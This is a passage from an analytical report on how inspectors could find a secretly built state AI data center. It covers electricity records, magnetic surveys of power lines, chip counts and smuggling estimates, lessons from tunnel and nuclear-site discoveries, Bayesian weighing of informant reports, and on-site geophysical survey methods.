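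The comparison becomes useful lower down the grid. The power entering a substation must equal the power customers receive plus a few percent in losses. If a substation handles 300 megawatts and customers' meters account for only 170, the 130-megawatt gap is too large to be explained by losses.

Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, uses this kind of comparison to find illegal cryptocurrency miners, who often bypass their meters to steal power. It has put smart meters in local substations to spot supply that no customer is paying for. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that drones then looked for unexpected heat above shops and empty houses, and police followed with handheld sensors to check for irregular power use. The energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that investigators had found 13,827 premises since 2020 where miners were stealing power, and that the thefts had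 cost the utility about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion).

At an assumed price of 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the stolen power averaged about 200 megawatts in total, or 15 kilowatts per site if every mine ran the whole time. Most presumably ran for less time and drew more power while running, but a typical mine was still hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the hall. A utility can find small loads when it owns the meters and wants to find them, but in this case the theft created a gap between supply and billing. A state that builds a secret hall can avoid that gap by recording the electricity under another name.

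Inspectors would then have to look at how the load varies over time. Most towns and businesses use much less power at night, but Koopmanschap and Barten describe the typical data center load as high and continuous, with little difference between day and night. Large training runs can add sudden swings. Meta reported that power use at its Llama 3 cluster could change by tens of megawatts at once when thousands of chips paused or restarted together. An operator can smooth out these swings with batteries or by giving idle chips dummy calculations to run.

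With full access to the records, inspectors could work in this order:

1. List every point where the high-voltage grid supplies more than about 50 megawatts. The threshold should be well below 130 because newer chips need less power, and because the builders may split the supply between two lines.
2. Keep the loads that stay nearly level through nights, weekends and seasons.
3. Set aside customers whose products match their electricity use. Aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so a smelter drawing 130 megawatts should ship about 80,000 tonnes a year.
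4. Follow the feeder lines from the remaining substations and compare their end points with satellite images. A large line to a supposedly disused mine would be a strong cue.
5. Survey or visit the few sites that are left.

The third step doesn't work for cryptocurrency mines, which ship nothing.

### How many other loads look the same

In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated with 70 percent confidence that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts, including 110 to 225 above 100 megawatts. They made a rough estimate for the largest sites by counting 84 major sites at Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, assuming that 80 percent of them exceeded 100 megawatts and that China had half as many sites of that size, and adding an allowance for other companies. They expected their counts to miss many data centers in China.

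There are more large data centers now. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) counts 1,360 large data centers run by the biggest cloud and internet companies at the end of 2025, with almost 800 more in the pipeline. It does not give a minimum size in megawatts, but the 1,360 operating sites have 48 percent of the world's data center capacity. Applying that share to IDCA's global total of 67.7 gigawatts gives an average of 24 megawatts per site. Other companies have large data centers too, so the number above 10 megawatts is probably now near or above the top of Pilz and Heim's range.

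The hall's load is quite ordinary for an AI site. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) projects from public plans that 391 AI-oriented facilities will have a combined capacity of 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, an average of 124 megawatts each.

Heavy industry adds many more large electricity users. China smelts more than 40 million tonnes of aluminum a year, which takes about 64 gigawatts, nearly 500 times the hall's load. A leading chip plant can draw 100 megawatts or more. Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match because they also consist of racks of chips running day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines in the United States, with an estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or an average of 75 megawatts per mine. The largest reach 500 megawatts.

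The number of customers with a similar load grows quickly as the load shrinks. The table combines Pilz and Heim's counts with Koopmanschap and Barten's examples of similar customers, and uses the reference case's 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

| Steady load | H100s it could run | Data centers worldwide above this load, 2023 | Other customers with similar loads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 MW | 77,000 | 110 to 225 | Smelters, chip plants, large cryptocurrency mines |
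| 10 MW | 7,700 | 335 to 1,325 | Paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | 770 | No direct estimate; at most 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telecom offices |
| 0.1 MW | 77 | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone |

Much of the growth probably comes between 10 megawatts and 1 megawatt. According to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), most data centers that companies have built draw about 1 to 2 megawatts or less.

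A cheating state could exploit this by splitting the hall into smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a training run spread over 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each site would need only about 6 megawatts, which they think is too little to reveal it. They expect such a run to become feasible, and they expect that a state determined to cheat would accept a cost increase of, say, 30 percent.

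But 20 sites also give inspectors 20 chances. If each site independently had a 10 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 88 percent. The state would also have to rely on 20 crews to keep the secret. Splitting is therefore risky unless the chance of finding each small site is very low. The table suggests that it may well be that low when power is the only cue.

### Tracing power lines from the air

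Inspectors who don't trust the utility's maps can trace the grid themselves. Happer and colleagues describe airborne magnetic sensors, already used to map large grids in the 1990s, that could detect power lines up to 40 kilometers away and as deep as 100 meters underground. The sensors had a noise level of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ tesla in a 1-hertz band. From a height of 100 meters, they could resolve ground features about 5 meters across.

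Such a range is unusual, but physically plausible. A long straight wire carrying a current I produces a magnetic field of

B = μ₀I/(2πr)

at a distance r, where μ₀ is the magnetic constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷ in metric units. This field falls in simple proportion to distance, while the field of a compact machine falls with the cube. The currents in a line's three wires nearly cancel each other's fields, but they are never perfectly balanced. An imbalance of 1 ampere would give 5 × 10⁻¹² tesla at 40 kilometers, 100 times the sensor's noise. The real field would be weaker because the unbalanced current returns through the ground and cancels part of it.

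A sensor with a range of 40 kilometers has a swath of 80 kilometers, so an aircraft could in theory search the reference country in 120,000 kilometers of flying. But the sensor detects the grid rather than the hall, and most inhabited places are within 40 kilometers of a power line. The fields of many lines overlap at the same frequency when measured from far away, so the crew has to fly low and close to separate them.

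Inspectors would therefore do better to start at a known substation and follow the lines out of it. China has roughly 900,000 kilometers of lines at 220,000 volts or more, about a fiftieth of the distance a gradiometer survey would require, and inspectors would need to follow only a small part of that. If they had 100 suspicious substations with 20 kilometers of unexplained line at each, they would have 2,000 kilometers to follow, or about a week's flying for one aircraft. Happer and colleagues also considered it a key goal to find the substations that feed an underground facility.

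Satellite images already show overhead lines, so the aircraft would be most useful for finding buried cables and checking whether a line carries current. Builders can weaken the field by laying the three conductors close together, which also makes the cable easier to bury. The flights also need access to the country's airspace, except when surveying a strip along the border.

Once a crew has found the right line, someone can attach small sensors to its cables, insulators or towers. Happer and colleagues thought such sensors could draw power from the line's field and send their readings by radio. Changes in current would show when the facility was busy, and distortions in the waveform could reveal the kind of equipment inside. Rectifiers, which convert alternating current to the direct current that chips need, produce such distortions. But smelters use large rectifiers too, so the distortions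 would not prove that the facility runs chips.

### False records and private power plants

The records belong to the state under suspicion. If it also controls the utility, it can list the hall as a smelter or connect it behind a real smelter's meter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that power monitoring is limited against an unwilling state because it requires cooperation from utilities. The state still runs some risk of detection if it falsifies records, because they have to agree with other evidence. For example, if a smelter draws 260 megawatts but ships only 80,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, about 130 megawatts of its power use is unexplained.

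The state can also avoid the grid. A private power plant is becoming less suspicious, since many ordinary data centers now build their own to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Xie and colleagues report that new transmission lines can take four to eight years in advanced economies, while gas turbines can be installed within weeks. They project that on-site generation will supply 20 percent of the electricity for AI-oriented data centers in the United States by 2030, most of it from simple gas turbines.

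But a private plant needs fuel. At 35 percent efficiency, a gas turbine plant producing 130 megawatts burns gas at a rate of about 370 megawatts, or roughly 870,000 cubic meters a day. That much gas requires a pipeline, and gas companies keep records too. Running the plant on diesel would take about 30 tanker trucks a day. The site would also give off nearly three times as much heat as it would on grid power, which makes it easier to spot in thermal images from orbit.

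Nuclear and hydroelectric power are harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors with outputs from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts, so covert generation on this scale may be possible. A reactor needs no pipeline and little fuel traffic, though its builders would have to hide a nuclear project as well as a data center. An underground hydropower station could supply a data center inside the same mountain, with no power line outside and plenty of cold water for cooling. Inspectors might notice that the station delivered less electricity than its water flow should produce, if they could measure both.

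### Counting the chips

Chip records can show whether enough chips are unaccounted for to fill a hall, but they reveal almost nothing about where the hall is. Inspectors estimate how many chips manufacturers have made and subtract those whose owners they can identify. No hidden cluster can contain more chips than the remainder, as long as the identified chips are really where their owners say.

Koopmanschap and Barten apply this to Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million untraced. That sets only a loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since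 a million H100-equivalents would fill ten reference halls.

The limit is also uncertain because the number of chips in the traced group is estimated rather than counted directly. Epoch AI estimates the largest companies' purchases of Nvidia chips from Nvidia's statements about its top customers, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. A 10 percent error in the 15.7 million would be about 1.6 million, more than Koopmanschap and Barten's entire remainder.

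Knowing who bought the chips may not be enough either. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) discusses Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips are mostly newer models and have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, slightly more than the reference hall holds. Nobody has shown that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

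Such cases are the raw material for Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing power smugglers brought into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The estimate combines two methods:

| Method | Starting point | Main adjustment | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversion | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press reports | Only about a quarter of diversion comes to light | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
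| Resale | Number of sellers in China times chips sold by each | About 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | Weighted average, favoring diversion | | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The detection rate is the weakest number. Epoch AI bases it partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows a range of 10 to 80 percent. The resale estimate is a useful check because it doesn't depend on that rate, but both methods use some of the same cases.

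Trade statistics provide another clue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In the largest smuggling case, $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers provided about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

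Smuggled chips are not necessarily in a secret hall. Selling them is legal in China, and one seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. At 300 per order, filling the hall would take more than 300 orders. But a single large operation could supply enough. US prosecutors allege that the buyer in the Supermicro case could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered, and that most went on to China.

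### What missing chips mean for a search

A chip count changes the probability that a hidden hall exists. For illustration, suppose inspectors start with a 20 percent chance that the reference country has one. Suppose a count would find at least 100,000 H100-equivalents missing in 95 percent of cases where a hall exists, and in 30 percent of cases where none does, because of poor records and ordinary smuggling. By Bayes' rule, finding that many missing would raise the probability of a hall to 44 percent, while a clean count would lower it to about 2 percent. A clean count would be the more informative result, but it is hard to achieve with estimates as loose as the current ones.

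Even at 44 percent, the chance that the hall is in any particular square kilometer is only 1 in 22 million, so inspectors still don't know where to send a survey crew. But if the missing chips are 100,000 H100s in one place, they now know to look for a site that draws about 130 megawatts.

Suppose the grid records produce a list of 500 large, steady loads, and the hall is on the list if it exists. Each load then has a prior probability of about 1 in 1,100 of being the hall. That is about 20,000 times the prior for a random square kilometer, but it is still too low, because an alarm from the instrument in the earlier example is more likely right than wrong only when the prior is above about 1 percent. To reach that level, inspectors would have to cut the list to about 44 sites by checking production figures, feeder lines and satellite images. If there were a one in four chance that the hall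 had its own power plant, they would have to cut it to 33.

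## Narrowing the search with human sources and intelligence

An electrician who has worked in a hidden underground hall could shorten the list of suspicious electrical loads faster than any comparison of meters and feeder lines, because he could name the mountain the hall is under. He might also be lying, or wrong about where he was. Past searches for hidden tunnels and weapons plants show how often insiders supplied the first lead and what instruments contributed afterward.

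### Tunnels under the Korean border

The hunt for North Korean tunnels under the demilitarized zone is a useful precedent because the tunnels were deep, narrow and mostly in hard rock. The hunt had been going on for 23 years when Happer and colleagues described it. The searchers questioned defectors about exact locations, studied aerial photographs and drilled holes hundreds of feet deep. They lowered magnetometers and other sensors into the holes, sent electromagnetic signals from one hole to another, and listened for digging. The eastern mountains were so steep that the searchers lost at least one drilling rig there.

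According to the U.S. Army, a South Korean patrol found the first tunnel without instruments in 1974, when it saw steam rising from the ground and heard explosions underneath. Intelligence reports then suggested that there were more tunnels around Cholwon, near the middle of the zone. A Korean mineral company drilled 69 holes in that area and found nothing.

South Korea asked the US Army Corps of Engineers for help because the Corps's local office had long experience drilling water wells. The Corps's crews began work in March 1975, in three shifts a day, and after 12 days a drill broke into a void 155 feet (47 meters) down. Korean War Educator, a history website, lists this second tunnel as 2 meters wide and 2 meters high. Even if the company had drilled its 69 earlier holes in a single line across the tunnel's path, they could therefore have tested only about 138 meters of that line.

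A defector reported the third tunnel, near the truce village of Panmunjom. He knew the area from the northern side, and the searchers could not match his description to a point visible from the south. On June 10, 1978, they detected an explosion in an abandoned borehole. A geologist on the drilling team blames it on a faulty dynamite charge from years earlier. The team dug toward the spot and reached the North Korean tunnel on October 17.

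Instruments were most successful with the fourth tunnel, 145 meters down in the eastern mountains. Lavin and Rogers describe the search in *North Korean Infiltration Tunnels and Clandestine Tunnel #4*. Geologists mapped the granite while geophysicists searched with seismographs at depths of 100 to 500 feet, parallel to the faults that cut the ridge. Drilling crews from both armies then sank boreholes, and the searchers date the discovery to December 24, 1989. They estimated that the North Koreans had advanced about 4 meters a day, so digging probably took around two years. The tunnel is deeper than the reference hall, so it is the strongest Korean evidence that geophysical methods can help at such depths, but the crews were working on the ridge above it and had permission to drill.

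Happer and colleagues attribute the four discoveries mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. That is only roughly right, since finding the second and fourth tunnels also took a lot of skilled drilling, but the drillers needed to know where to start. The North Koreans made listening harder by blasting while their artillery was practicing nearby, to mask the seismic signals.

The search also produced expensive false alarms. *Cable the British Defense Attache in Seoul, 'Suspected North Korean Tunnel'* (Bates, 1979) describes a site where six boreholes had struck cavities. A crew dug a tunnel to reach them, and all six turned out to be natural. The South Koreans remained convinced that a North Korean tunnel was nearby and planned more holes with a new high-speed rig, while the Americans seemed skeptical. Bates, the attaché, suspected that the South Koreans were trying to save face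 after a leak to the press and had nowhere else to look.

It is still unclear how many tunnels the searchers missed. Defectors reported about a dozen complete by the 1970s, which would mean most went undetected. The National Interest's *North Korea's Most Lethal Weapon Isn't Nuclear Weapons (It's Underground Tunnels)* gives a common estimate of 16 to 20 more, based on photographs, defectors' accounts and the sound of blasting. One defector, Kim Pu-song, claimed to have seen nine while working as a surveyor.

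In 1999, Happer and colleagues thought that a growing number of defectors might lead to the discovery of more tunnels. But Choe (2012) reported in *South Korean tunnel hunters* that nobody had found one since 1990, despite thousands of drilling operations by the army and private enthusiasts.

The other tunnels may not exist, but the failure to find them is weak evidence of that. Suppose the searchers drilled 5,000 holes in a single row along the zone's 250 kilometers. A tunnel 2 meters wide crossing the row would have only a 4 percent chance of being hit. If sensors in each hole could detect it from 10 meters away on either side, the chance of finding it would be about 40 percent. The actual holes were probably clustered around suspected sites, so a tunnel elsewhere would have been even less likely to be found.

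### Smugglers' tunnels from Mexico

Drug smugglers have provided a much larger sample. US authorities found the first tunnel under the Mexican border in May 1990, and by 2021 they had found roughly 250. That figure combines three counts:

- 146 up to 2010, from a government assessment described in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Drug Smuggling Tunnels Skyrocketed After US Tightened Border Security* (2017).
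- 67 in fiscal years 2011 to 2016, from GAO's *Border Security* (2017), a report by the auditing arm of Congress.
- 40 from 2017 to 2021, from the Cato Institute's *CBP Has Found 40 Tunnels Under Trump's Border Wall*, which used records that the institute obtained from US Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

These counts do not show what led agents to each tunnel. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP's Strategy to Address Illicit Cross Border Tunnels* (2012) allows a rough guess, because it describes how each type of tunnel is usually found. About 16 percent were crude, shallow tunnels, which often collapse and leave sinkholes that patrols can see. Another 42 percent connected to storm drains or sewers, which special teams patrol. The remaining 42 percent were sophisticated tunnels with features such as electric power and rails, and intelligence from criminal investigations had helped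 locate these.

If agents always found each type of tunnel in its usual way, about two-fifths of the discoveries came from intelligence and the rest from patrols and collapses. Geophysical sensors would account for almost none. The true share for intelligence may be higher, since an informant can also point agents to a drain. The sophisticated tunnels are the most relevant to finding a hidden hall, because their builders had the money to dig deep and conceal the entrances.

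In 2010, information about a tractor-trailer at a warehouse led investigators to a cross-border tunnel, according to the Senate Caucus on International Narcotics Control's *Illegal Tunnel Activity on the Southwest Border* (2011). The investigators put the truck under surveillance, and Border Patrol officers stopped it at a checkpoint and found 10 tons of marijuana. The investigators then returned to the warehouse and found 16 more tons and the exit of a 600-yard tunnel. They alerted the Mexican military, which located the other end in Tijuana.

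Even agents who know the right building can miss a tunnel. In December 2009, Mexican police entered a warehouse just as a bathroom floor, mounted on hydraulic jacks, was sinking back into place over a shaft. The shaft led to a tunnel 90 feet deep and more than 800 feet long. A federal prosecutor told senators that if the police had arrived moments later, they might never have noticed it.

Informants sometimes expose a project before it is finished. Of the 146 tunnels in the 2010 assessment, agents found 67 before completion and 62 afterward; the assessment gives no status for the other 17. But officials evidently don't agree on what counts as complete, because only months later the chair of the Senate caucus spoke of 137 completed tunnels.

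CBP began working with other agencies and private companies in 2008 to find a suitable tunnel sensor, but by 2012 it had found no technology that worked well in its conditions. GAO reports that the Department of Homeland Security was still comparing the options in November 2016. Lance LeNoir, who led the San Diego team that enters and maps the tunnels, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that his colleagues had been testing "every viable technology on the planet." Mike Vigil, a former drug enforcement official, told Business Insider that instruments that measure ground density give many false readings in loose, sandy soil.

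LeNoir uses seismic sensors, acoustic devices and ground-penetrating radar to complement human sources. According to KSL's *Border Patrol 'tunnel rats' plug underground passages*, leads from informants and neighbors have been the most trusted way to find tunnels. Investigators in San Diego went door to door at warehouses near the border and mailed 700 letters to property owners to explain the signs of digging. Patrols also continue to find tunnels. According to The New American's *Border Patrol Finds Tunnel From Tijuana Into San Diego*, agents inspecting a storm drain in El Paso found a finished tunnel in January 2025.

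### Israel and the advantage of a border

Israel's experience is probably the best argument for using instruments. During the 2014 Gaza war, its army destroyed 32 tunnels, 14 of which reached under the border. The army had known about some of them but had no dependable way to find the rest, so its troops had to enter Gaza and look for the shafts. Israel then invested heavily in detection technology, partly with American money. Over the next few years, the army announced that it had found more than a dozen further tunnels with the help of new methods.

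Residents near Israel's border with Lebanon had complained for years of digging noises under their homes, but early checks found nothing. In 2014 the Israeli army set up a team of intelligence officers and technical specialists. After about four years of preparation, the army began drilling along the border in December 2018, and within six weeks it announced that it had found six tunnels dug by the armed group Hezbollah. The army said at the time that the deepest was 55 meters down. It has not disclosed how much it relied on sensors and how much on spies or residents, so outsiders can't use the six tunnels to judge what the sensors can do alone.

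The border made the task much easier because an attack tunnel has to pass under it, so the army could search along a line instead of across an area. In 2021 Israel completed an underground barrier with sensors along its 65-kilometer border with Gaza. Placing sensors every 50 meters along a line of that length would take 1,300 of them, while a grid with the same spacing across the reference country would take 3.8 billion.

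*Tunnel Detection* (Ballard, 1982), a US Army study, reports tests of some 28 geophysical methods and recommends a quick survey from the surface, followed by boreholes at suspicious places. In one test, a two-person seismic crew needed about 15 hours of labor per 1,000 feet. At that pace, surveying a single line along the entire Korean demilitarized zone would take about 12,000 hours of labor, or six years' work for one person. However, the test caves were no more than about 30 meters deep, and a search for deeper tunnels would need longer seismic lines and stronger sources.

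Israel also controls one side of each border, so its crews can leave sensors in place for years to pick up the sounds of digging, and can drill as soon as one records something. The builders of a secret data center have no reason to tunnel under a border, and they would control all the land around the site.

Conditions inside Gaza were less favorable because there was no single line to monitor. The territory covers only 365 square kilometers, 1/26,000 of the reference country's area. Thousands of people had helped build its tunnel network, and Israeli officials had studied it for years, but the officials still underestimated its length. In the first months of the war that began in October 2023, while Israeli troops searched the territory on foot, officials raised their estimate from about 400 kilometers to between 560 and 720.

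### Natanz and Fordow

Iran's two main uranium enrichment plants are closer to the reference case, since each was a large industrial facility that a state wanted to hide inside its own territory. The first public cue to Natanz came from the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group. On August 14, 2002, it announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which it described as a fuel production plant.

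The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, obtained commercial satellite images of the area. In December it published them and concluded that the site was probably for enriching uranium in gas centrifuges. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in February 2003. They saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant and underground halls that Iran intended for some 50,000 more.

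The exiles' announcement had narrowed the search from a country of 1.6 million square kilometers to the area around one town. The images then revealed a great deal because Iran had dug the halls as open pits and had not yet covered them with concrete and earth. If Iran had tunneled into a mountain instead, analysts would have seen only a tunnel entrance and a pile of excavated rock.

Iran tunneled into a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Satellite images that the IAEA later examined showed construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, but tunnels at a military base could have had many uses. In September 2009, US officials said they had been watching the site for several years but had become confident only that year, based on several independent sources, that it was for uranium enrichment. Press reports in 2023 credited a senior Iranian official who spied for Britain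 with revealing the plant's purpose in 2008.

Iran told the IAEA about Fordow on September 21, 2009, apparently because it had learned that the site had been discovered. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the discovery four days later. When inspectors arrived in October, they found a plant with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet installed. Analysts estimated that roughly 80 to 90 meters of rock lay above it, almost as much as covers the reference hall.

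At Natanz, a human source gave the public a location, and images helped outsiders work out the site's purpose. At Fordow, images showed underground construction, and human sources helped explain why it was happening. In the public accounts, geophysical instruments played no role in either discovery. A decade earlier, Happer and colleagues had written that without plans or human sources, they could hardly imagine learning more about a closed site than its general size, shape and function. A human source could also take an instrument inside. Happer and colleagues suggested that a navigation device hidden on a tunnel boring machine would map a facility better than any remote method they had studied.

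It is less clear who first knew about Natanz. US intelligence had apparently been following the site before August 2002, and according to some accounts, a foreign intelligence service passed the information to the exiles. If so, a government that heard about Natanz from both the exiles and that service would have had only one source.

### What an unreliable source is worth

The exile group that was right about Natanz has been wrong since. In 2015 it announced that Iran had a secret underground enrichment plant in a Tehran suburb, and presented a photograph of a heavy shielded door as evidence. Independent analysts found the same photograph on the website of an Iranian company that sells safes. A source's record helps in judging a new report, but one success, even a famous one, is weak evidence that the source is reliable.

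Several reports can also be wrong together. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that four human sources had described truck-mounted Iraqi laboratories for making biological weapons. The main source, a defector code-named Curveball, later admitted making up his story. US military intelligence had already labeled another of the four a fabricator, but the warning did not reach the people preparing the speech. A sincere source can also mislead if he saw a real tunnel but guessed wrongly about its purpose. Suspicions about a North Korean tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri, for example, led to a US inspection that found no nuclear facility.

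Bayes' rule shows how much such reports should change a search. Suppose a disused mine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the reference hall, about the same as for one entry on the earlier list of electricity loads. A defector then names the mine. Suppose the chance of getting such a report is 20 percent if the hall is there and 0.5 percent if it is not. The report is 40 times as likely if the hall is there, so it multiplies the odds by 40 and raises the probability to 3.8 percent.

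A second report multiplies the odds by 40 again, but only if the second source learned about the hall independently. If he is repeating what the first one said, his report adds nothing. Inspectors often won't know which is true. Let c be the chance that the second source is repeating the first, and assume that a repeated story is as likely to arrive as a true one. The second report then multiplies the odds by

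0.20 / (0.20c + 0.005(1 − c))

The factor is 40 when c is zero, 8 when c is 10 percent, and 2 when c is 50 percent. The last column of the table adds a survey with the instrument from the earlier example, which gives an alarm at 95 percent of sites with a hall and 1 percent of sites without one.

| Reports naming the mine | Probability of a hall | Probability after an instrument alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
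| None | 0.1% | 9% |
| One source | 3.8% | 79% |
| Two, the second certainly repeating the first | 3.8% | 79% |
| Two, with a 50% chance of repetition | 7% | 88% |
| Two, with a 10% chance of repetition | 25% | 97% |
| Two, certainly independent | 62% | 99% |

A single doubtful source is enough to make the survey worthwhile, because about four in five alarms would then be correct. Inspectors therefore don't have to settle whether the defector is honest before they send a crew. If the instrument gives no alarm, the probability that the site holds a facility falls from 3.8 to 0.2 percent, and they can move on to the next site on their list.

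The table also shows that even a 10 percent suspicion that the second source is only repeating the first cuts the probability from 62 to 25 percent. Intelligence services make it hard to check whether sources are independent when they share conclusions but conceal their sources. An inspector who receives the same location from three governments may be getting information that all three took from one engineer. A report with details that the first source couldn't have known, such as the layout of a different tunnel, is better evidence of independence than another government's assurance.

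The 0.5 percent figure holds only if a false report is unlikely to name this particular mine. A fabricator who has studied satellite images will choose a place with a portal and a power line, because it looks plausible. False reports are therefore more common for the most plausible-looking sites, and each report about them is weaker evidence. The state could also send a false defector to make inspectors waste visits.

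### The facilities that nobody found

These cases include only facilities that somebody found, which could distort the lesson. Suppose that half of all hidden sites have an insider who talks, and that no instrument can find the others. Human sources would then account for every discovery, and a historian might conclude that they work very well, although half the sites would still be secret. The record shows what led to past discoveries, but not how likely the next hidden facility is to be found.

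The size of the workforce gives some idea of that likelihood. If N people know the secret and each has a chance p per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so within T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

If 1,000 people know about a site and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so is 39 percent after one year and 78 percent after three. With 100 people, it is only 14 percent after three years. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that people decide independently, but a state can frighten all of them at once. It can also house workers at the site, drive them there at night or tell them that they are building an ammunition store. The Korean defectors show that a source may know about a tunnel without being able to say exactly where it is.

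Searchers also tend to look where they have succeeded before. CBP bases its map of high-risk areas partly on the locations of earlier discoveries, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. GAO found that 62 of the 67 tunnels discovered from 2011 to 2016 were in two of the nine Border Patrol sectors along the Mexican border. Soil and buildings explain much of this concentration, since San Diego has easily dug clay and warehouses on both sides of the border. But fewer people would also have been looking for tunnels in sectors with few earlier discoveries.

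Secrecy may hide successes as well as failures, so the near-zero share of discoveries credited to instruments on the Mexican border could be too low. An agency with a sensor that worked would have good reason to credit an informant instead, so that smugglers or foreign governments would not adapt. GAO's public report leaves out sensitive details about the technology's capabilities, and investigators told the inspector general's auditors that they might need sensors that operate covertly.

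However, agencies protect their informants at least as carefully, because informants can be killed if they are exposed. The report about a British spy at Fordow appeared 14 years after the plant became public knowledge. So secrecy could make human sources look less important than they were, and nobody outside the agencies can tell which effect is larger.

A secret network of sensors along a border or around a suspected mountain is quite plausible, but a secret sensor that could search a whole country for the reference hall by its gravity is not, because range grows much more slowly than sensitivity.

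## Surveying a suspected site

Suppose a defector has named a disused mine, satellite images show a new power line to it, and the host country has agreed to let a survey crew in. The site covers 2 by 2 kilometers of valley and hillside. The crew begins with quick, cheap methods and uses the results to decide where to apply slower ones. Ballard's cave tests provide labor rates for several of these methods, though work on a hall 100 meters down would probably take longer.

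### From the first walk to the drill

For the first day or two, a few people walk the site with maps, satellite images, binoculars and a thermal camera. They record the positions of portals, air shafts, substations and rock heaps. Some vents are easier to find from a distance, because warm exhaust makes the scenery behind it shimmer. Happer and colleagues calculated that an observer 3 kilometers from a vent could readily detect this through a 6-centimeter lens if the background was 7 kilometers beyond the vent. The method works poorly from overhead because the ground is only a few meters behind the hot air. The crew may establish that there is a tunnel, but not how far it goes or whether anything is running inside.

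Passive listening comes next, because it works only while machines are running, and the crew's own blasting and drilling would disturb it. A few vibration sensors may show that something is running under 4 square kilometers of rock, but locating it takes a denser array. Ballard describes a portable one that US mine-safety officials kept ready for locating trapped miners. It had seven groups of seven geophones, typically 250 to 300 meters apart, and a crew could set it up in three or four hours. In 12 trials, people pounded on the roof of a mine at a spot unknown to the surface team, whose worst location errors were about 45 meters.

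A steady hum is harder to locate than pounding. Ballard also visited a West Virginia coal mine where nine buried geophones covered 39 square kilometers and located roof falls and blasts to within about 75 meters. But the system's amplifiers suppressed many steady signals, which reduced false alarms. Its engineers also filtered out the mains frequency because overhead power lines interfered. Inspectors looking for a data center would need to keep those signals.

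The crew should also take magnetic readings, perhaps 25 at 400-meter spacing, each averaged over a couple of minutes. Happer and colleagues suggested measuring the vertical part of the field because natural magnetic noise may be mostly horizontal. After about a week, including nights and a weekend, the crew has a rough map of where machines are running and a record of when they run. The machines' depth is much less certain, and a mine pump might account for all the signals on the map.

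A gravity survey can show whether rock is missing near those machines. The crew takes readings at 400 stations, 100 meters apart, and measures the height of each. The earlier estimate of four crew-days assumed 100 stations a day. Ballard's figures work out to 30 hours of labor per 100 stations, and his stations were only 3 meters apart. At that rate, two people would need seven or eight working days, plus time for the longer walks. The survey produces a contour map showing perhaps three anomalies worth a closer look, any of which could be a natural cave or a pocket of weathered rock.

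To choose between these explanations, the crew runs seismic or electrical lines across the three anomalies. For a seismic line, it sets off small charges and times the waves' arrival at a row of geophones. For an electrical line, it passes a current through the ground and maps the ground's resistance. Ballard recommends making a seismic line four to five times as long as the target is deep, so up to 500 meters here. Two crossing lines over each anomaly would total 3 kilometers. At his rates of 15 hours of labor per 1,000 feet for seismic work and 18 for electrical, two or three people would need seven to nine days. If the lines show straight edges, somebody probably dug the void, but it could still be an old mine gallery.

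Drilling into the anomaly can settle whether there is a void. If the drill misses, the crew can put a transmitter in one borehole and a receiver in another to look for a void between them. For holes about 60 meters deep, Ballard estimates that this survey takes 8 hours of labor with seismic waves or 2 with radar, not counting the drilling, which could take days per hole. Equipment failures can also delay the survey. At one of Ballard's test sites, two teams' sound sources failed before they could survey the cave, and a third team completed the work more than a year later.

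This work would take one small crew roughly five or six weeks, or less if several crews worked at once. The host could shorten it greatly by letting the crew inside. Drilling makes most sense where the host denies that anything is there, since no operator would want a drill to break through the ceiling of a room holding $2.5 billion worth of chips.

### Void, use and purpose

The survey has to answer three separate questions, and most instruments help with only one or two of them.

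| Evidence | Is there a void? | Is it in use? | Is it a data center? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gravity grid | Yes, if it is large and shallow enough | No | No |
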